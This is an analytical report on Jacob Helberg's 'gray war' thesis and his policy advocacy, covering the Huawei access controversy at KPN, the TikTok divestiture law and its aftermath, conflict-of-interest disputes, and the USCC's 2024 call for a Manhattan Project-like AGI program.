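# Jacob Helberg's "gray war" thesis and his advocacy on China and artificial general intelligence

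## What Helberg means by a "gray war"

Jacob Helberg is an American technology-policy adviser who has been a senior State Department official since October 2025. He argues that the United States and China are already fighting a war through everyday technology, which he calls the "gray war". He made the case at length in *The Wires of War*, published in October 2021, and in much of his public work since then he has tried to turn it into policy.

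The idea came out of Helberg's job at Google. He led the company's internal product policy against foreign interference from 2016 to 2020, according to USCC's *Jacob Helberg*, an official biography. Soon after he joined, Google learned that a Russian state-backed group was using Google accounts to spread disinformation and influence US politics, according to Axios's *Book* (2021). He later advised the chief executive of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, and sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission ("the Commission"), a 12-member body that advises Congress and cannot make policy. He was a member when the Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-like program for artificial general intelligence. He also helped found the Hill and Valley Forum, a network of technology investors, executives and members of Congress, and campaigned for the 2024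 TikTok law. At the State Department, he has launched Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains.

Strategists use "gray zone" for hostile state action that falls between peace and armed conflict, such as covert propaganda or sabotage that nobody admits to. Helberg goes further, claiming that these scattered incidents form one systemic struggle between US-led democracies and China-led autocracies. In this report, dual-use technology means civilian technology that also has military or intelligence uses. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary.

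### How civilian technology becomes a weapon

In a summary of *The Wires of War*, Helberg writes that the most powerful states avoid open war with each other because their economies are now so entangled that it would do all of them too much harm. They still struggle for power, he argues, but by means short of war.

Helberg explains why those means are civilian with what he calls the "usability-destructiveness paradox". He draws on Hans Morgenthau, the twentieth-century theorist of international relations, who observed that a country with only high-yield nuclear weapons can threaten another with total destruction but can do very little else to it. The more a weapon destroys, the less often a government could rationally use it. Drones, 5G networks and AI are at the other end of that scale. They can do serious harm, but the victim will often struggle to prove who was responsible, so the attacker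 runs much less risk of damaging retaliation.

Helberg conflates limited damage with deniability here. Limited damage makes a violent response look disproportionate, while deniability makes any response hard to justify. A punitive tariff is mild but not deniable, since a government imposes it openly. The paradox is strongest for tools that are both mild and deniable, but it is also hard to test, because if Helberg is right, proof of an attack will often be missing.

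He then divides the fighting into two fields. One is the front end, which is what users see on their screens. He argues that censors there now push pages down the feed instead of blocking them. He describes two methods, neither of which removes what others have written. In "firehosing", a government publishes so much material on a topic that users no longer see anything else about it. In "information laundering", it publishes its own story and artificially amplifies it until a fringe narrative reaches mainstream forums.

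The back end is the hardware that carries and stores data, such as phones, satellites, fiber-optic cables and 5G networks. It worries Helberg more than the front end, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Wires of War* (2021), and the contest over it is mainly with China. He argues that "wires in the ground" now count alongside boots on the ground, because whoever controls the hardware can read, block or alter what passes over it, and a state can lose political control of its own territory without a foreign soldier entering it.

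The last step in Helberg's argument is that "de-industrialization is disarmament", because a rival that makes the hardware can withhold supplies or tamper with them. He tells of a 2011 dinner at which Barack Obama asked Steve Jobs what it would take to make iPhones in the United States, and Jobs replied that those jobs were not coming back. Helberg thinks American policymakers have treated that answer as a law of nature for a generation.

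### Huawei inside the Dutch network

Helberg's example of back-end control is Huawei, the Chinese telecom-equipment maker, and KPN, a large Dutch operator. The case illustrates nearly every step of the argument and shows where the evidence is lacking.

KPN began using Huawei technology in 2009. When its subsidiary Telfort needed a new customer and billing system, Huawei asked a quarter of what the other bidders did, according to documents that the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant obtained and Computer Weekly described in *Reports raise alarm over Huawei access to Dutch networks*. KPN was also considering letting Huawei fully manage the Chinese equipment in its mobile network. The Dutch security service had warned KPN several times about espionage, and KPN asked the consultancy Capgemini to assess the risks.

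Capgemini delivered its report in 2010, and KPN kept it secret until De Volkskrant wrote about it in April 2021. Six Huawei technicians at KPN's headquarters managed equipment at the core of the network, where they could reach unencrypted data and had a program that let them listen to any call. Capgemini wrote that Huawei staff could eavesdrop both from KPN's buildings and from China, that Huawei knew which numbers the Dutch authorities were tapping, and that it was breaking its agreements with KPN. The network had 6.5 million subscribers, and Huawei staff could listen to the calls of the prime minister, Jan Peter Balkenende, NL Times reported in *Huawei was able to eavesdrop on Dutch mobile network KPN* (2021). The list of tapped numbers may have been the most sensitive information, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to work out which of its people the Dutch were watching.

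So a foreign company won a commercial contract on price and gained a position that a spy agency would want. Helberg links the company to the Chinese state through civil-military fusion, the Chinese doctrine of using private firms for state purposes. In West's (2025) account of *The Wires of War*, fusion and heavy subsidies together make Huawei a potential instrument of Beijing. Huawei says it would never hand network data to the government.

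Nobody has shown that Huawei listened to anyone, and the Dutch trade publication Computable pointed out that no proof of eavesdropping had been supplied. Huawei kept no log of its access, and the software was entirely in Chinese, so Capgemini could not establish whether or how often anyone had used it. Outsiders cannot check Capgemini's reasoning because the full report has never been published, as the University of Strathclyde commentary *Huawei's ability to eavesdrop on Dutch mobile users is a wake-up call* notes.

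Both companies deny wrongdoing. Huawei called the claims about Balkenende's calls "completely untrue", according to City A.M.'s *Huawei and Dutch telecoms firm hit back over spying report*. It also maintained that its staff had always worked with KPN's explicit authorization, which contradicts Capgemini. KPN said that the report analyzed risks and did not establish that Huawei had monitored anyone. It said it had never observed Huawei taking customer information in all the years since, but there was no log that would have shown this. KPN added that none of its suppliers "has" uncontrolled access or the ability to eavesdrop, but that statement was about 2021, not 2009.

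After the report, KPN dropped its plan to outsource full maintenance of the core network but kept awarding Huawei contracts for parts of its 3G and 4G core, as The Irish Times reported in *Huawei could have eavesdropped on Dutch mobile network's calls, report says*. It turned to the Swedish firm Ericsson only for the 5G core. It is unclear why KPN kept using Huawei. Either it thought it had the risk under control, or the price was too good. People inside KPN told De Volkskrant in 2021 that Huawei employees still held administrator rights on the core platform.

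The Dutch telecom regulator investigated after the 2021 story. Its findings, which reached parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2022), concern the current security of KPN's wiretap system and do not resolve what happened in 2009 and 2010. The regulator found that KPN alone decided who got into its systems. But it also found administrators who lacked the required certificate of conduct and confidentiality agreement. They had no personal accounts, so more than a decade after Capgemini's warning, nobody could properly trace what each of them did. The regulator fined KPN €450,000.

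In 2024, Huib Modderkolk, the De Volkskrant journalist behind the original reporting, further alleged in a book that Huawei had for years used a hidden path through a KPN server room to view, change or delete customer data, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *'Huawei accessed personal data via server room at KPN'* (2024). KPN and Huawei again denied any spying.

Later accounts often turn the claim that Huawei could eavesdrop into a claim that it did. TelecomTV's *KPN shaken to the core by Huawei espionage allegations* says Huawei was "able to" eavesdrop on any subscriber, then adds "and did". Two days after the story broke, a witness told Canada's parliament that Huawei had targeted judicial interventions and so helped China identify operations against its spies (openparliament.ca, 2021). Helberg is more careful, writing that the assessment showed Huawei "can have" unfettered access, which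 fairly reflects what De Volkskrant published.

His generalization from it is less secure. He concludes that control of hardware can let a government access, block and manipulate "any data" that runs over it. But the access at KPN came from unsupervised technicians with high privileges, so it depended as much on how KPN ran its network as on who built it. A company that supplies antennas is not in the same position. The Dutch cabinet made this distinction in 2019, when it excluded Huawei from the 5G core but let it keep supplying radio and antenna parts. An operator also cannot read an end-to-end encrypted message, though it can block the message or see who is talking to whom. The danger is not limited to Chinese suppliers either. In a passage that Schneier (2025) reproduced in *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance*, a Chinese technology executive who had left the country says that "any system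 of communications" has a back-end platform that someone could use for eavesdropping.

### The $75 billion and the CIA

Helberg also writes that the CIA estimates Chinese subsidies to Huawei at $75 billion. The figure almost certainly comes from a Wall Street Journal article, *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei's Global Rise* (Yap, 2019), which reported that Huawei had access to "as much as $75 billion" in state support. The Journal calculated the figure itself from company statements, land registries and other public records, and the article does not mention the CIA.

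The CIA reportedly made a different claim to allied governments that year. It accused Huawei of taking money from the People's Liberation Army, China's National Security Commission and a third branch of state intelligence, according to TechNode's *CIA warning over Huawei* (2019), which summarizes a story in The Times of London and gives no sum. The CIA described its confidence as strong but short of certain. Unless the agency privately arrived at the same total as the Journal, Helberg has combined two separate stories. At the time, the CIA's claim did not prevail even among allies. Fortune (2019) reported that Britain approved some Huawei equipment within days, and that German officials said they had received no "concrete indications" against the company. Britain later banned Huawei from its 5G networks.

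"Subsidized to the tune of" also misdescribes most of the money. About $46 billion of the Journal's total consists of loans, credit lines and other support from state lenders. Tax savings account for up to $25 billion, land discounts for $2 billion and grants for $1.6 billion. A credit line is an offer to lend, and Huawei told the Journal that customers had seldom drawn more than 10 percent of the largest one, worth $30 billion. Money that customers do borrow is a subsidy only to the extent that the interest rate is below market. The Journal found loans at around 3 percent when the Chinese benchmark was about twice that, so each $10 billion outstanding would have saved borrowers roughly $300 million a year. Huawei described its grants as small and its tax breaks as open to other firms. In a rebuttal that Converge Digest reported, it put government research subsidies at under 0.3 percent of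 revenue.

Huawei received a lot of state support by the industry's standards. In the five years to 2018, its grants were 17 times what Nokia reported, and analysts and customers told the Journal that state help let Huawei undercut rivals by about 30 percent. Cheap credit could also determine which company built a country's infrastructure. When Pakistan wanted a surveillance system for Islamabad and could not pay for it, a Chinese state bank offered a 20-year loan of $124.7 million on the condition that Pakistan choose Huawei, and Pakistan skipped competitive bidding. The deal supports Helberg's account of back-end expansion better than the headline number does.

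### The remedies, and the small place of AI

Three of the book's proposals matter most for Helberg's later career. The first is a democratic "techno-bloc", in which allied countries use trade policy to build a shared and secure information infrastructure. The second is for the United States to be able to impose "cyber sanctions", which would restrict access to platforms and technologies controlled by hostile governments, as both punishment and protection. The third is for the government to vet what American companies do abroad, much as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States screens foreign purchases of American assets for security risks. The Kirkus review of *The Wires of War* also lists proposals for a Western alternative to Chinese 5G, much more technical aid to developing countries, and an overhaul of science and engineering education.

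The KPN case suggests that the techno-bloc would do more than American factories to replace Chinese suppliers. KPN replaced Huawei in its core network with a Swedish supplier, and the other obvious candidate, Nokia, is Finnish. Ronald Prins, a Dutch security specialist, warned that there would soon be no Western supplier left. That is Helberg's worry about industry on a European scale, but it concerns whether allies keep a supplier in business in any of their countries. In West's retelling, too, bringing all manufacturing home is not feasible, so the United States should recover what is critical and leave some of the rest to trusted allies.

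AI plays a small part in the gray war thesis. Helberg mentions it once in his summary, in a list with 5G and drones. Publishers Weekly mentions his account of how AI and deepfakes could make propaganda more disruptive and harder to spot. The chapter titles of *The Wires of War* (2021), which Perlego lists in full, refer to software, hardware, sovereignty and a "Sputnik" moment, but not to AI. AGI doesn't appear in the chapter titles, Helberg's summary, the publisher's description or the reviews. The 384-page book may mention AGI in passing, but it had no part in the thesis as Helberg presented it in 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. The race for AGI was added later, and the arguments for it need to be judged separately.

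### "War" or "competition"

Helberg knows that the word "war" puts people off. "Calling it a competition is a disservice," he told a conference on November 30, 2021 (*'We're talking about a war'*, Mashayekhi 2021). He said it is not the end of the world if Japan and Germany sell more cars than American companies do, but with China the survival of democracy is at stake, and China is using every tool it has. The word also sets priorities, since a government at war knows what comes first. Stephen Ward, a cybersecurity investor on the same panel, agreed that the fight was uneven but was less gloomy. He thought the United States had done well for a country that follows rules its rivals ignore.

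Helberg says the question raised by the older label, "new Cold War", is whether we are living through *a* cold war, not whether we are reliving *the* Cold War. The difference is substantial because the United States and the Soviet Union never had the trade, shared supply chains or personal ties that join the United States and China. Helberg regards those ties as the weapon. In the first step of his argument, they also help deter open war, so cutting them could weaken the restraint on which the whole argument rests. He does not resolve this tension in his summary.

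Reviews of the book were mixed. Kirkus found it "unnervingly convincing". Datta (2022), in *The 'Gray War' combat zone*, wrote two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that the predictions seemed prescient, though he called the thesis broad. Literary Hub's page on *The Wires of War* classes Joseph C. Sternberg's review in The Wall Street Journal as a pan. In the passages that Book Marks excerpts, Sternberg grants that the account is comprehensive but calls it "often jumbled". He was irritated to find little new in it, because he thought a former Google manager must have known more than he told. He read the recommendations as a plea to trust elites. Publishers Weekly was otherwise favorable but was unpersuaded that breaking up the big technology companies, one of which Helberg had left only the year before, would endanger national security.

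Sternberg's most serious criticism is that Helberg looks only at "the foes outside the gates". This omission matters in telecoms. *The Huawei Moment*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, traces the American decline partly to US companies that preferred short-term profit to research in an industry whose product generations last 10 to 15 years. The companies made that choice themselves, though Chinese subsidies made it more costly. The line between democracies and autocracies is also less clear than Helberg's thesis requires. Datta, writing in India, points to his own government's apparent use of Pegasus, a phone-spying tool, and to laws that let it requisition private data. His list of gray-zone attacks includes the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel.

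The word "war" also obscures how uneven the evidence is. There are documented acts for the front end and for Russia, namely the propaganda of 2016 and the attacks on Georgian and Ukrainian networks that preceded Russian military action. For the back end and for China, Helberg's leading example, KPN, shows only that Huawei was able to spy. The missing logs at KPN fit his prediction that good attacks leave no trace, but they are equally consistent with Huawei not having spied. The vulnerability was serious enough to justify KPN's decision to keep maintenance in-house either way, but it does not establish that a war is under way.

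Politicians of both parties still endorsed the book. The jacket endorsements on Simon & Schuster's page (2021) come from the Democrats Bill Clinton, Ro Khanna and Cory Booker, and from Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman.

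## How the thesis reached Congress: the TikTok law and the Hill and Valley Forum

Helberg's book reached Congress partly through Kevin McCarthy, the Republican who became Speaker of the House in 2023. Helberg told the Washington Post that McCarthy displayed the book on his wall and passed it around to fellow Republicans (*The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*, carried by the Daily Herald). McCarthy later appointed Helberg to the Commission, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group.

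In 2022 Helberg brought about 100 venture capitalists and lawmakers to a dinner on Washington's Embassy Row, mainly to introduce legislators to young companies that wanted to sell defense technology to the government, such as the weapons maker Anduril. Founders Fund, the billionaire Peter Thiel's investment firm, had backed many of these companies, and Helberg's husband, Keith Rabois, was then a partner there. The firm later helped pay for the gatherings.

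More dinners followed, and they became a private channel between investors and lawmakers of both parties, including Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chair of the House committee on China. The group held its first public event, the Hill and Valley Forum, in May 2024. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, attended, as did Senators Cory Booker and John Thune. Founders Fund sponsored the dinner, and the Revolving Door Project lists Palantir as a sponsor of the annual event. By March 2026 the headliners included the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase and senior executives from Palantir and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley's DC Summit Shadowed by AI Concerns, War in Iran* (2026).

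The Hill & Valley Forum's *Why We're Here* describes the event as a "neutral, credible forum." It is bipartisan, but it is hard to call it neutral when its sponsors sell to the government and its founder was campaigning for a bill.

### Who got the bill through

For more than a year Helberg accepted every speaking and television invitation and flew to Washington three times a week. He argued each time that Congress should treat TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, as a tool of the Chinese Communist Party. He said he had spoken to over 100 members of Congress about it, according to The Intercept's *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War*.

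Accounts differ on how much this mattered. The Washington Post credited his group with helping to draft and promote the law. The New York Times gave a different account, which Steve Scalise's office reposted as *ICYMI* (2024). In that account, Scalise, the House majority leader, began the effort in March 2023 with another Republican, Cathy McMorris Rodgers. Gallagher's committee took it over that summer, and from November the Justice Department advised on wording that could survive a court challenge. The article mentions Helberg once, as one of several Silicon Valley figures who spoke out in favor. A lawyer on Scalise's staff said that no outside company had helped with the draft. The lawyer had an interest in saying so, but the Times interviewed 15 people who had shaped the bill, and its account suggests that Helberg had little part in writing it. He more likely helped build support for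 it.

Other events won the bill votes. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, many members objected to what they saw as anti-Israel content on TikTok, and advocates of the bill told The Dispatch that this was a turning point. The company then hurt its own cause by urging users to phone Congress. Some of the callers sounded like children, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said the calls turned "lean yeses into hell yeses".

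The House passed the bill by 352 to 65 in March 2024. The Senate passed it by 79 to 18 in April, but as part of a package with aid to Ukraine, so the vote overstates support for the TikTok measure alone. President Biden signed it on April 24. The law barred American companies from distributing or maintaining the app unless ByteDance sold TikTok's US operations within 270 days.

### The case against TikTok

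Soon after the signing, Helberg told the journalist David Remnick in WNYC Studios' *How a Tech Executive Lobbied Lawmakers for the TikTok Ban* that ByteDance "does the bidding" of the Communist Party and that the party uses TikTok for propaganda and surveillance. In the terms of the gray war thesis, TikTok is a front-end weapon that also collects data.

Helberg began with China's 2017 national intelligence law, which requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep quiet about it. ByteDance staff in China could therefore be handing over data without telling their American colleagues, though this is conjecture. He said "you could easily imagine a scenario", and Remnick asked whether Congress should legislate on imagined scenarios.

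Helberg replied that the United States already limits foreign ownership of traditional media, and that the threat there is just as hypothetical. This is a good answer to Remnick's question, because governments often restrict ownership when waiting for proof of abuse would mean acting too late. But it only justifies a precaution, and Helberg was also claiming that the abuse had already happened. In the interview, he stood by his earlier description of TikTok as the "most potent espionage operation" China had ever carried out against the United States.

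Helberg relied on former employees for evidence of what TikTok had actually done. Evan Turner, the most recent, said that he had an unofficial manager in China and had to send ByteDance workers in Beijing spreadsheets with the names, email and IP addresses, and demographic details of hundreds of thousands of American users. Helberg added that TikTok had stored data on American celebrities in China, which the company said was a different category of data. He thought all this contradicted sworn testimony by TikTok's chief executive that American data stayed on American servers, and he accused the executive of perjury.

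If Turner is right, data went to ByteDance in Beijing. His account, as Helberg told it, doesn't include ByteDance passing the data to the Chinese state. The intelligence law makes that transfer possible, and its secrecy clause would make it hard to detect, the same problem as with the missing logs at KPN. ByteDance has repeatedly denied doing the government's bidding, and TikTok has said it would not give Beijing user data. That March, Fortune (2024) reported that the US government had not definitively proven that China was accessing the data. Helberg said there was more in classified briefings, but told Remnick that he had relied on public information in his own conversations.

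Helberg answered the free-speech objection by saying that TikTok "is a newspaper", not a public square. Facebook and Instagram, he said, show people what their friends and the accounts they follow have posted, whereas TikTok chooses the videos and so has complete editorial control. The comparison is awkward for him because American law lets foreigners own newspapers, though it restricts foreign ownership of broadcasters, which need a government license. The First Amendment also protects a newspaper's editorial choices very strongly.

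Helberg argued that TikTok uses this control for China, citing the Network Contagion Research Institute's finding that the app's content matched Chinese censorship rules. One of the institute's studies compared numbers of posts on TikTok and Instagram. A gap between the two could come from suppression or from TikTok having different users, and post counts are not enough to distinguish these causes.

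### The ruling and the sale

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the January 19 deadline, based solely on concerns about data collection. Chinese law could compel ByteDance to share data, the app collected a great deal of it, and China had spent years building datasets on Americans. According to the government, ByteDance had also refused to stop sending American user data to China to train the recommendation algorithm.

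TikTok's lawyers argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get such information. The Court answered that judges owe Congress "substantial deference" on such predictions, and that it was reasonable to infer that China might use ByteDance to get the data even if it had not yet done so. The justices did not use the classified evidence. The ruling therefore supports Helberg's precautionary argument but leaves open whether any espionage took place.

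The justices also declined to base their decision on concerns about propaganda. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". By that reasoning, Helberg's newspaper comparison helps TikTok, because newspapers exercise editorial discretion.

Helberg had predicted that the courts would uphold the law and that TikTok would be banned if it was not sold by the deadline. The deadline passed, but ByteDance took the app offline only briefly. After returning to office, President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the ban for 75 days, then repeatedly extended the delay. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified progress toward a sale. The Justice Department wrote to Apple that the company had broken no law by carrying TikTok and that the government was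 "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, called this a radical theory under which a president can nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers.

The sale closed in January 2026. American and other investors took 80.1 percent of a new joint venture, TikTok USDS, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, according to MLex's *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order* (2026). The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Emirati fund, each hold 15 percent. The venture stores American data on Oracle's servers, reviews the code, moderates content and retrains the algorithm on American data. ByteDance still owns the algorithm, which it licenses to the venture, and keeps the e-commerce and advertising businesses. The arrangement differs mainly in ownership from Project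 Texas, ByteDance's earlier proposal. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, pointed out how closely it follows that proposal, which the Biden administration had judged inadequate.

That difference matters because the people who check the code no longer work for a ByteDance subsidiary. But the law also barred "any operational relationship" between the two sides, including cooperation on the algorithm, and a continuing license looks very much like one. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the law as rushed, wrote to the venture that the deal violated the law's spirit, "if not the letter". He cited a Justice Department official's court declaration that TikTok had about two billion lines of code and that Oracle estimated a review would take three years. He also warned that ByteDance could hide a malicious change in an urgent security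 patch, forcing the venture to choose between installing it quickly and checking it properly. FDD (2026), a hawkish think tank, also concluded that Beijing could still influence what the app shows.

The administration has treated the problem as solved. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the American version of TikTok no longer posed the risks that led to the app's earlier ban from government devices. It based this on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel. In August the White House budget director told agencies that staff could use TikTok on government devices (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). Congress is less satisfied. The House Select Committee on China planned a public session on TikTok's algorithm for September 2026, but TikTok withdrew and is now due to appear on December 15, according to Kommersant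 (2026), which cites the news site The Information.

Masnick, Bode and colleagues argue in *tiktok ban*, a running series on the blog Techdirt, that the panic was baseless because users still have the app that officials had called a security nightmare. That goes too far, since a government can neglect a real danger. But a year of non-enforcement is hard to reconcile with the belief that a hostile power was running its greatest espionage operation through 170 million American phones. The deal reduces the data risk if the storage rules hold, but it does less about the algorithm, which was the center of Helberg's propaganda claim. No public evidence has emerged that Beijing used either the data or the algorithm.

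### From TikTok to AI

By the time of the May 2024 forum, Helberg had moved on to AI. One of its topics was "America's Readiness for an AI Pearl Harbor". Trump, then a candidate, sent a video in which, Forbes reported, he thanked Helberg for a "very productive" meeting on AI.

People familiar with the work told the Washington Post that Helberg and his associates were preparing an executive order for a second Trump presidency that would dismantle Biden's AI rules, including safety reviews for next-generation models. The group also planned to press for more government grants and contracts for AI, which could benefit many of its members. Helberg declined to comment on the draft. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order when he returned to office, and the Revolving Door Project writes in a profile that Helberg "got exactly what he wanted". The outcome matched his aim, but the profile does not show that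 the White House used his text.

Helberg told Forbes that existing laws already govern AI appropriately and that "a morass of red tape" would hurt the United States in its competition with China. This put him at odds with some of the technology leaders who had backed him on TikTok. One unnamed Silicon Valley figure told Forbes that until recently Helberg "didn't have a view on AI". The criticism is anonymous, but it is consistent with his 2021 thesis, which contains little about AI.

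Helberg wanted Congress to act on TikTok before anyone had proved harm, but he opposed new precautions on AI. These positions are consistent if the contest with China takes priority, because a forced sale hurts a Chinese company, whereas safety reviews burden American ones. The argument then depends on how much the reviews would have slowed American developers, which can't be judged from the phrase "a morass of red tape."

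### The Palantir dispute

Throughout the final push for the TikTok law, Helberg was both a member of the Commission and a paid adviser to Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive. Bill Hartung, who studies the defense industry at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, told The Intercept that this was "a clear conflict-of-interest". In his view, people in Helberg's position present China as a mortal enemy that the United States can beat only by subsidizing technology companies, including Palantir. The experts The Intercept consulted saw no legal conflict that would have kept Helberg off the Commission.

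Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a broader charge in the Washington Post. He said the group had pushed to ban a platform "on the speculation of self-interested tech millionaires" and was now warning of AI catastrophe when it actually wanted public money and no interference.

When Remnick raised the issue, Helberg said, "Palantir's not involved." He said he had campaigned against TikTok since 2020 and that the app had nothing to do with Palantir's business. He joined Palantir only in 2023, which supports his account, and nobody has shown how the company would profit from a sale of TikTok. But Hartung was complaining about hostility between the United States and China, which could bring Palantir more military work whoever owns the app. Karp and another executive had talked about China on earnings calls with investors. Gallagher, who co-sponsored the bill, left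 the House in April 2024 to join Palantir.

Helberg answered the wider charge by telling the Post that companies profited from making weapons in World War II, "but then didn't the whole country benefit even more?" He is right that a supplier's profit doesn't make a policy wrong, but his comparison assumes that the country is now at war, which his critics dispute. During World War II, Congress also taxed excess profits at up to 95 percent and let the government take back money from contractors who had earned too much.

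Scott Amey, general counsel of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, made the more modest request that Helberg make clear, whenever he recommended a policy, whether he was speaking as Karp's adviser or as Congress's. Helberg's official Commission biography began with his job at Palantir, but no one mentioned the company at the Commission's February 2024 hearing, where he called TikTok a "scourge".

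## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-like AGI program

On November 19, 2024, the USCC put AGI at the top of its ten key recommendations. Its *2024 Report to Congress* asked Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire an AGI capability. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during World War II.

The Commission's definition of AGI set two standards. The systems had to at least equal people in every kind of mental work, and they also had to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched people at everything would meet the first standard but not the second, so a government paying contractors to build AGI could not tell from this definition when they had succeeded.

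The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Congress usually appropriates money one year at a time, and a company is more willing to start a data center that takes years to build if the government has committed to using it. The Commission also wanted Congress to direct the defense secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in defense procurement.

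The Commission did not propose a budget for the program or name an agency to run it. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, told Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". He noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. Both had, but the Army directed the Manhattan Project, and the government owned the plants and the bombs. The Commission did not specify whether the government would own an AGI or rent one from a company.

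### How a DX rating works

Under rules based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, suppliers fill orders with a DX rating first. Next come orders with a DO rating, which most military orders carry, and then ordinary commercial orders, which have no rating. The Pentagon reserves DX ratings for a few urgent programs, such as the mine-resistant trucks it rushed to Iraq in 2007.

Suppose an American chip company has 10,000 AI chips to deliver in June. A cloud company ordered 8,000 of them in January, and an Air Force program placed a DO-rated order for 4,000 in February. In March, a contractor on the AGI program places a DX-rated order for 7,000. The chip company has to fill the contractor's order first, although it came last. The Air Force gets the remaining 3,000 chips and waits for another 1,000, and the cloud company gets nothing in June. The contractor also passes the rating on to its own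 suppliers, so the makers of its cables and transformers must move its orders up their queues too.

The rating changes which buyers get chips but does not increase the supply. Companies inside the program would gain at the expense of those outside it, which could include other American AI developers. The rating also has little force abroad. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made nearly all of the most advanced American-designed chips in 2024, according to the report's technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The US government could require Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, to fill some orders before others, but it could not direct TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

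### Helberg's part and Kuiken's

All 12 commissioners, including Helberg, voted to approve the report. Because it contained 32 recommendations, the vote doesn't show how strongly each commissioner supported the AGI recommendation, but they did agree that it was among the ten most important.

Helberg spoke for the proposal in the press, but Kuiken appears to have introduced it. Kuiken told Axios what he had said to his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table". No public record names the person who drafted the text. Helberg's documented role was co-chairing the February 1, 2024, hearing on emerging technology that fed into the chapter, voting for the report, and defending the proposal to Reuters on the day it came out. Kuiken's name does not appear on the Commission's list of members until after that hearing.

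### The case for a race

Helberg argued from history, telling Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). At the February hearing, he had also argued that because China has about four times the population of the United States, its economy could be four times as large, and perhaps its military too, if its workers became as productive as Americans (USCC, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, 2024). His prepared statement concluded, "And so parity means the West is losing."

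AGI could speed up the development of every other technology. A country with machines as good as its best researchers could run thousands of copies of them and pull ahead in chips, weapons and medicine at the same time. According to The Washington Times (2024), Kuiken said the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China developed AGI first.

The case for government involvement is that companies cannot remove some of the obstacles themselves. Helberg told Reuters that energy was a significant bottleneck for training large models, and he gave faster permits for data centers as an example of what a public-private partnership could do.

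Helberg's population argument doesn't easily apply to AGI. If machines do the work, the number of chips matters more than the number of workers, and the United States has more chips. The historical argument also offers limited reassurance, since the Manhattan Project gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for only four years, partly because Soviet spies were working inside the project. An AGI lead might last longer if each system helped to build the next, but the Commission did not make that argument.

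The recommendation doesn't mention energy permits, which the government can speed up without an AGI program. Money may be the smallest obstacle. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's dollars. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by a member of the Commission's staff, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google put at least $350 billion into AI capital expenditure in 2025.

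### Is China racing towards AGI?

Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covers AI, went through the Commission's 793-page report when it came out. He found nothing in it to support Helberg's claim, and found AGI mentioned only where the Commission recommended racing to develop it.

The technology chapter supports Lovely's view. The Commission described Chinese work on chips, cloud computing, models, data and military AI, and judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and models. It cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, had said that Chinese companies were at least two years behind in AI, although some analysts thought two Chinese models had already matched GPT-4 by some measures. The Commission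 also documented China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and its hopes of using AI to "leapfrog" the American military, but a country can have these serious ambitions without trying to build AGI.

Helberg did not mention AGI in his opening statement at the February hearing or in his questions to the panel on military AI. He asked whether the Chinese military was training models to target Americans with propaganda. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND could not point to public Chinese research on this but said he would not be surprised if it were happening. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought it prudent to assume so, though he noted the lack of good public information. Helberg then asked whether ByteDance might be using TikTok data to train a language model. Neither witness had specific knowledge of this, but Stokes agreed "for the record" that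 there was a risk. Ngor Luong, then at CSET, who later wrote *Two Loops* for the Commission, listed the need for "accurate, evidence-based assessments" first among her recommendations (Luong 2024, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*).

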